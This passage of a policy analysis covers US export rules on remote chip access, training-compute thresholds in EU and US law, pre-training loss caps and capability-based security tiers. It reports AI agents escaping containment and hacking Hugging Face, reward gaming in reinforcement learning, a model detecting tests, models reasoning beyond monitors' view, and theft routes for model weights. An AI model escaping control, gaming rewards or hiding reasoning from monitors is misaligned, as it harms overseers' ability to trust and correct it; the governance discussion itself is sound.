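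BIS made a further claim about the past. It now maintains that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips in a data centre where a company from Macau or a D:5 country was the buyer, or used more than half of the total computing remotely. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told operators in November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Operators therefore have two tests to consider:

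| Data centre | Share used by Chinese companies | Their aggregate TPP | Older control (over 50%) | New control (over 12 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s, 300 rented by one Chinese company | 60% | 4.7 million | Applies | Does not apply |
| 50,000 H100s, 1,000 rented by one Chinese company | 2% | 15.8 million | Does not apply | Applies |

The older test measures an operator's dependence on one kind of customer, while the newer one measures amount. A small operator whose main client is Chinese is therefore at greater risk under the older test. BIS advises companies that violated that test to report themselves. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Those claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice, which an operator could reasonably have relied on.

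### The dispute over legal authority

BIS's legal authority to do all this is unsettled. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over exports of goods, software and technology. A foreign company that rents out chips it already owns does not export any of these to its customer. WilmerHale concludes that BIS appears to be asserting wider authority than before, extending to services that foreigners supply to other foreigners. It also argues that BIS apparently accepted that it needed a new law when it backed the Remote Access Security Act.

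BIS has a reasonable argument that its authority covers new shipments. It has long refused exports because of the buyer's intended use of the goods, and a sale by someone who knows the chips will serve a prohibited customer is a similar case. An agency may already have a power that it asks Congress to confirm.

The argument is weaker for chips already abroad. BIS relies on its rule that a change in the use of exported goods within a foreign country counts as a transfer. But when the Japanese operator signs a new customer, its machines stay in the same building, under the same owner, doing the same kind of arithmetic. BIS must therefore argue that a new customer for the service is a new use of the chip. If a court rejected that claim, the licence requirement for new exports could survive, but the provisions on existing data centres would be hard to defend.

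The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between departments.

BIS controls the supply of new chips, so it does not depend entirely on winning in court. An operator that ignored the rule might be unable to buy the next generation. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and stricter chip licensing among the possible consequences.

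### Systems that only recommend

BIS excludes commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. It defines them as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The definition does not cover anything that generates new text, images or software. The supplier must send BIS a report that states the customer's name, the amount of computing and the checks the supplier made.

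The exclusion frees Chinese shopping sites and video apps from a rule aimed at military uses, whereas a rule based on scale alone would have to include them. But it is the hardest part of the rule for an operator to check. A customer could train a recommendation model on weekdays and a language model at the weekend, using the same chips. To tell the difference, the operator would have to rely on what the customer says, read the code, or look for signs in telemetry.

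The word "exclusively" may also disqualify many real systems from the exclusion. A shop that uses one model both to choose products and to write their descriptions would not qualify, even if the writing used only 1% of the computing. To keep the exclusion, the shop would have to run the two tasks on separate chips and count the writing towards the threshold.

Katten points out that the text of the rule exempts these systems without a time limit, but a passage in BIS's commentary gives operators serving them 90 days before they need a licence. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its commentary, but an operator with a large Chinese retailer as a customer would still be wise to ask BIS before 17 February.

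### Data centres in the United States and other gaps

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because, according to the National Law Review, the licence requirement applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Oslo can therefore rent them in Ohio without one, unless another restriction, such as a sanctions list, applies to it.

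There is a case for treating operators in Ohio and Oslo differently, because American investigators can serve a subpoena on the one in Ohio or order it to cut off a customer. But they would first need to know that the customer was there, and the 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers is dormant. At present only the operator in Oslo has to find out who owns its tenants. Foreign cloud companies may well suspect that the difference is meant to move business to American ones.

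Chinese customers cannot avoid the rule just by moving to a provider in a third country, because BIS still regulates chips made abroad with American technology. BIS also tightened the rules on foreign factories that make chips to Chinese designs.

A customer could also avoid the threshold by splitting its rentals. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would stay below the threshold with each one, but together the chips could perform about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year. Splitting would make it harder to train a single model, but a finished model would be easy to run because each site can hold its own copy. A chip supplier that collected customer checks from all ten operators might notice the same name, but the customer could sign each contract through a different shell company.

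### Whether everyone gets screened

The rule restricts a small group of customers, but an operator has to check all its customers to find them. The 2024 proposal for cloud companies had the same problem, since providers would have had to question Americans to find out who was foreign. Under the 2026 rule, operators have to ask customers about their owners, in every country outside the United States where operators use these chips.

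BIS's wording encourages broad screening. It refers to whether "any" customer of the data centre has owners from the listed places, which is wider than the licence test of headquarters and ultimate parents. A German engineering firm in which a Chinese investor holds a tenth of the shares does not need a licence, but the data centre's operator would have to find out about the investor and mention it. The text that law firms quote sets no minimum stake like the 25% cut-off in the 2024 proposal. Some data centres also host websites and email on ordinary servers, so a literal reading would include customers who never use an AI chip, among them the small and anonymous ones whom critics of the 2024 proposal wanted to protect.

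An operator can use arithmetic to reduce the screening it has to do. One with fewer than 758 H100s and no linked sites cannot pass the threshold, whoever its customers are. It needs to check only whether customers from Macau or a D:5 country use more than half of its computing. A larger operator can screen its largest customers first. Suppose it has 20,000 H100s, of which 15 customers rent 19,400 and 3,000 small customers share the other 600. Even if every small customer were Chinese, they would together have 9.5 million TPP. The operator can skip screening all 3,000 as long as it has screened the 15 large customers and found that no more than 157 chips' worth of their access counts toward the threshold.

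This method works on either reading of the aggregation rule and uses only billing records for the small customers. If BIS counts each customer group separately, the operator can ignore almost everyone with fewer than 758 H100s and concentrate on small accounts that might secretly be linked. The method stops working when small customers make up much of the business. An operator that rents ten H100s to each of 2,000 customers would have to screen more than 1,900 of them before the combined total for the rest fell below the threshold.

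Jones Day describes the duties as layers of customer checks, and the company at each layer has a reason to ask the one below for more information than necessary. A server maker that faces penalties will prefer a signed statement about all 3,015 customers to a calculation about 15. The operator's easiest response is to ask every customer about ownership on its sign-up form. That is a modest burden for a registered company, much lighter than a passport check and a two-year log of visits, but it would fall on many customers who pose no risk.

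BIS could prevent most of this by accepting the calculation as "sufficient information" and limiting the question to customers who rent advanced chips. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

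## Training-compute thresholds in European and US law

The export rule of November 2026 limits how much computing power some customers can use at any one time. Under other rules in Europe and the United States, a developer takes on duties once the total number of operations used to train an AI model passes 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. Lawmakers use this total as an early proxy for what the model can do. These rules place almost no duties on cloud companies, which do not have to screen their customers because developers count their own operations.

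### What the lines amount to in chips

Turned round, the formula that providers can use to estimate a customer's FLOP gives the number of chips that a training run needs. Take a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100s that work for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips

Nvidia's B200 does roughly 2,250 trillion such operations a second, so the same run needs fewer than half as many of them.

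| Total FLOP | H100s for 100 days | B200s for 100 days | Cost on H100s at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 29 | 13 | $350,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 1,300 | $35 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 13,000 | $350 million |

A well-funded university group could afford the first row. The other two require a company's budget, although a great many companies can now afford the middle one.

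### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act sets basic duties for providers of all general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

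Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test the models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce EU-wide dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

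A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually decide the size of a large training run when they reserve the chips, so the notice can be due before training ends.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notice by showing that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. For example, a company that uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on a training run but ends up with a model far weaker than the leading ones could submit the test scores and ask for the lighter treatment. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, the heavier duties apply.

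The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a large effect on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This power matters for models such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that performed close to the best American models of the time. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the European line. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

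The Commission may change the 10<sup>25</sup> figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The figure is therefore a default that EU officials can override for one model or change for all models.

### The American lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first American training-compute threshold in October 2023. Besides the reports on foreign cloud customers, it required developers of powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, their security for the finished model and their safety test results. Unless and until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, this duty applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a peak of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second,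 or about 100,000 H100s. Commerce proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations outlasted Executive Order 14110. The AI Diffusion Rule used it for its control on unpublished model weights, and California adopted it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

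| Duty under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Only those above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Yes | With a summary of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes | |
| Give staff a way to report dangers | Yes | |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year | | Yes |
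| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using its own models internally | | Yes |

According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable events that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The revenue test spares young companies the more expensive paperwork, but it measures their ability to pay and is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and hardly any sales could train a model at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations without publishing a risk framework. The revenue test also applies only to companies that have exceeded the compute threshold, so a company with $10 billion in revenue is outside the law altogether if it has kept every model below that threshold.

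New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two numbers and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, used a threshold of $100 million in a developer's spending on training compute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with a similar one in Illinois and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

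*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how California should carry out SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the questions California still has to settle.

### What goes into the count

| Rule | Line | Operations that count |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Pre-training, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and other work before release that is meant to make the model more capable |
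| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Operations used to train the model, with no further list |
| SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Synthetic data is training material that another model has generated.

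The same model can be above a threshold under one of these definitions and below it under another. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to have an older model write practice problems, then spends 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> on pre-training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning. The total under the European definition is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. On a literal reading of California's definition it is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the model falls outside SB 53 unless the state treats writing the problems as part of the original training run.

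Training compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. The European list includes the operations that produced the answers, but neither list mentions those spent on training the large model. A distilled model can therefore have a modest compute total even though its abilities took far more compute to create. The first version of New York's bill covered such models separately if distilling them cost more than $5 million.

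A company that modifies someone else's model raises a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third as much compute as the original training, so a firm that adapts a downloaded model for customer service has nothing to report. California counts the original run together with later changes. This could arguably cover a start-up that makes small changes to an open model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though the state is unlikely to want its reports.

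Unlike TPP, the laws ignore the precision of the operations. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same chips may double the number of operations counted under the laws, with little or no improvement in the model.

### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models because it rises with capability on average, and because developers can estimate it before training and measure it during the run. Outsiders can check the figure against a cloud provider's bills.

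A large total is also hard to reach by accident. A company renting 29,000 chips for 100 days knows well in advance that it needs lawyers and safety staff. A court would also find it easier to decide whether a company passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations than whether its model has high-impact capabilities.

Heim and Koessler want a training-compute threshold to prompt closer scrutiny of a model, not to determine which safety measures its developer must take. They think officials should then rely on better evidence. The European law roughly follows this approach, since the Commission can hear objections and can also cover models below the threshold. SB 53 treats the threshold as final, at least for models below it, because California has no procedure for covering a model that turns out to be more capable than its training compute suggests.

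The two kinds of mistake are also not equally serious. The developer of a weak model that crosses the threshold files some unnecessary reports, whereas the government may know nothing about a dangerous model that stays below it. Where the duties are light, as in California, this is an argument for a low threshold.

### Algorithmic progress

Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known critique of compute thresholds. Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform large older ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Better data, distillation and more computation when a model is used can all make it more capable without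 adding much to its training compute. Hooker also found little justification for the specific thresholds governments had chosen, and recommended thresholds that change with the field and a broader index of risk.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. It then compares models' scores with the compute used to train them, to separate the gains due to larger training runs from those due to better methods. According to Epoch AI, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls to about a sixth each year.

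At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two. An ability that first appears at the American threshold would be achievable below the European threshold after about 15 months. The estimate is an average over frontier models and may not hold for every skill, but even if the yearly gain were only threefold, the ability would be achievable below the European threshold in just over two years.

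As a result, yesterday's frontier abilities reach people the law does not cover. The most advanced models can still stay above the thresholds, because leading developers can use the savings to build something better with the same or more compute. Whether the spread of older abilities matters depends on the harm. If an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, an equally capable model trained with less compute in 2028 would be just as dangerous. The later model is less of a worry for harms that depend on being ahead of everyone else's defences, such as finding software holes that nobody has fixed.

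As computing gets cheaper, more models also exceed a fixed threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> (90% intervals). They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

The lower figure, 103 models by the end of 2028, looks easy to reach. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. That is about 13 new models a year, and reaching 103 would take about 21 a year. Reaching the upper figure would take almost 80 a year. Anthropic alone released several new Claude models in 2026, so a rate well above 13 is plausible.

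The forecast is hard to check more closely than that because developers keep their totals secret and outsiders have to estimate them. The result also depends on whether three updated versions of one model count once or three times. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outside estimates had been too high, which casts most doubt on the forecast for 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Anthropic's disclosure

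In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), posted on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's own training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer. Kaplan attributed this to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has contributed more than compute to capability growth in recent years. According to 机器之心's press account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on one training run, even if it put no limits on the speed of its research.

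The statement does not name the models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as those in the Mythos and Fable lines, to have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He had previously guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the 8-bit format, and revised the figure down partly by assuming 16-bit training. His revision suggests that even careful outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of several.

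Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because a company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the law's compute threshold. But much of the law applies to individual models, so a company can release a model that advances the frontier at 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without the report that California requires for a frontier model. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another company might not.

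European law is less affected because a model well below 10<sup>26</sup> can still be above the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for large developers' duties to begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also acknowledged that publishing the data would hurt the company somewhat competitively. These statements go against Anthropic's own interest, which makes them more credible than most corporate statements about regulation. But lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about 15 months of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimates.

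OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. McCandlish blamed reliance on the current 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold for leaving the hack outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold could refer to compute, but the law also defines incidents narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as critical if it leads to death or injury, and a break-in at another company's servers usually causes neither. If the definition was the obstacle, a lower compute threshold would not have made the hack reportable.

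### The proposal to cap pre-training loss

Two weeks before Kaplan's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that developers agree on common limits based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training, together with other measurements. They would not pass each limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

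A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Pre-training loss is the average of these losses over a body of text the model has not seen, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Lower is better for both.

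OpenAI measures this loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where this probability passes 50%, but says he does not know what they will be.

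Loss has an advantage over a count of operations because it improves with better pre-training methods as well as with more chips. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who doubted that loss was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it "much better than just compute".

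Kaplan welcomed the data and answered with Anthropic's own. He considers loss an excellent research tool and a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, he compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
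|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was clearly more capable. Loss also failed to track capability across three versions of Claude Sonnet, which each had a loss of 0.279 while their AECI rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. The models in Kaplan's table date from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was getting most of its gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly. A loss cap might therefore fit 2026 better than it fits those earlier years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen between four and ten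 times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR found no comparable acceleration in capabilities, so the relationship between loss and capability is still not stable.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pre-training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. These changes need not harm the final product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a worse capability score would have to damage the product or lie.

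A cap on pre-training might also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers did not want. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and the large Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was in a test, which can by itself make a model behave better. The comparison also covers only four models.

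By contrast, OpenAI worries that as loss falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

A shared limit would also need a shared way to measure models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has 0.237, but the companies test on different text and may divide it into tokens differently, so the two figures cannot be used to tell which model is better. A common test text would have to stay secret because a developer could train on it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the comparison problem and that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

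### What could supplement or replace the number

Lawmakers could set the threshold relative to the largest training run instead of at a fixed amount of compute. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the number of regulated models steady, but a regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. A model could also drop out of scope without becoming any safer, because a competitor had trained a larger one.

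Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual training runs. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would turn much of the Californian and New York approach into federal law and override state laws. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large thresholds for revenue and spending on AI. A regulator can find both figures in a company's accounts without knowing anything about a particular model, and a large developer would not escape the scheme by training more efficiently.

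A test based on company spending fits Kaplan's view that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that he thinks it still matters, even though the total for a single run has become a poor guide. A spending test would still miss a small firm that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, and a training-compute threshold probably would too.

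According to 机器之心, Kaplan proposes that developers keep watching pre-training loss as an early warning. They would add broad capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI is speeding up AI research and how closely people supervise it. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. After training a new frontier model, the company would wait some days before using it in its own research, to allow time for testing.

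These measures indicate danger better than any count of operations. They also require outsiders to see unreleased models and internal research, which is reasonable for a few very large developers but would be absurd for a biology department with its own language model. A government that adopted them would still need an easy way to decide which companies to inspect, and a compute threshold could do that even if it ranked those companies' models poorly. The threshold would work best if it were low and carried light duties, and if the government could add models it missed.

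The EU already has the power to update its compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but only the legislature can change them.

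## Security and access requirements set by tested capability

The training-compute thresholds in European and American law work best as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Some AI developers already do that examination themselves. They test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon, and have promised what they will do if they find one. The usual response is to guard the model better against theft and let fewer people use its riskiest abilities.

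This arrangement affects few users of computing power. The security duties fall on the developer and the data centres that hold its models. Identity checks apply only to people who want abilities that are unavailable in the public version, so a company that rents chips for climate simulations does not have to pass them.

### RAND's five security levels

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run and can use it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords to armed break-ins. It defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

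| Level | Attacker it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

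SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort by a state they are meant to withstand. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they give top priority to only a handful.

At security level 3 (SL3), a data centre stores the model weights on dedicated machines and keeps its doors guarded or locked at all times. Staff often search the building for intruders and routinely check it for planted devices. Employees can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and they need a colleague's approval for sensitive actions. The company hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and to test what a disloyal employee could do.

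At RAND's SL4, a company protects model weights with hardware and physical controls as well as software. It isolates the machines that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them. It runs the model with confidential computing where the chips allow it, logs everyone who enters, and bans phones and other devices near the equipment.

The limit on outgoing data shows why the upper levels are expensive. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 230 days. At roughly 4 bytes per token, the same connection could carry only about 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for 500 users who each receive 50. A service with millions of users would need thousands of these connections, and a thief who controlled many of them could copy the weights quickly. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some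 thought them very useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Security advice is weakest for the models that would most need protecting. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a state that made the theft its top priority. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected some of the work to take years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since begun to draft a standard for data centres at that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

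A secure data centre protects only the model inside it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the security levels to the methods that make training more efficient, some of which an employee could pass on in a brief conversation. A rival with those methods could train its own model for less.

RAND did not decide which models need which security level. The AI Diffusion Rule required guards and limits on outgoing data at every trusted operator's site, regardless of what the models there could do. Developers' frameworks instead base the protection on the results of capability tests.

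### From a test result to a security standard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, in 2023. A past version of the policy, in the AGORA database, set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic then had to apply two sets of protections, together called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One makes the model harder to misuse. The other protects its weights from theft by non-state attackers, a standard roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3.

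Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied these standards, with Claude Opus 4. It had started preparing while its best model was still below the threshold, because it expected a later model to cross it. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic placed other goals, including some on security, in a public roadmap that it calls "ambitious but achievable".

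The policy now has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Because of the CB-1 finding, Anthropic filters dangerous requests, controls access and secures the model's weights. It gave only vetted customers direct access to Mythos 5.1 and released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with biological safeguards it had used on an earlier Fable model.

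Anthropic held the CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty". It had found the question harder for an earlier model, Mythos 5, calling its conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, including states, which the original ASL-3 security standard was not meant to stop. Anthropic may well exceed that standard, but the finding did not require it to.

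OpenAI gave more weight to uncertainty in a case about hacking. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber capability is Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. This uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to strengthen the encryption of the weights, isolate the machines used for testing and pause internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls.

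By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

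### Access for verified customers

A request to find weak points in a piece of code can come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from a criminal. OpenAI gave this example in February 2026 when it started a programme for verified security workers, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Instead, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, other partners and more than 40 organisations that maintain critical systems would use it to repair their software. By June these first users had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's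 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. In October it moved the members into the top tier of its wider *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; company registration; a description of the work |
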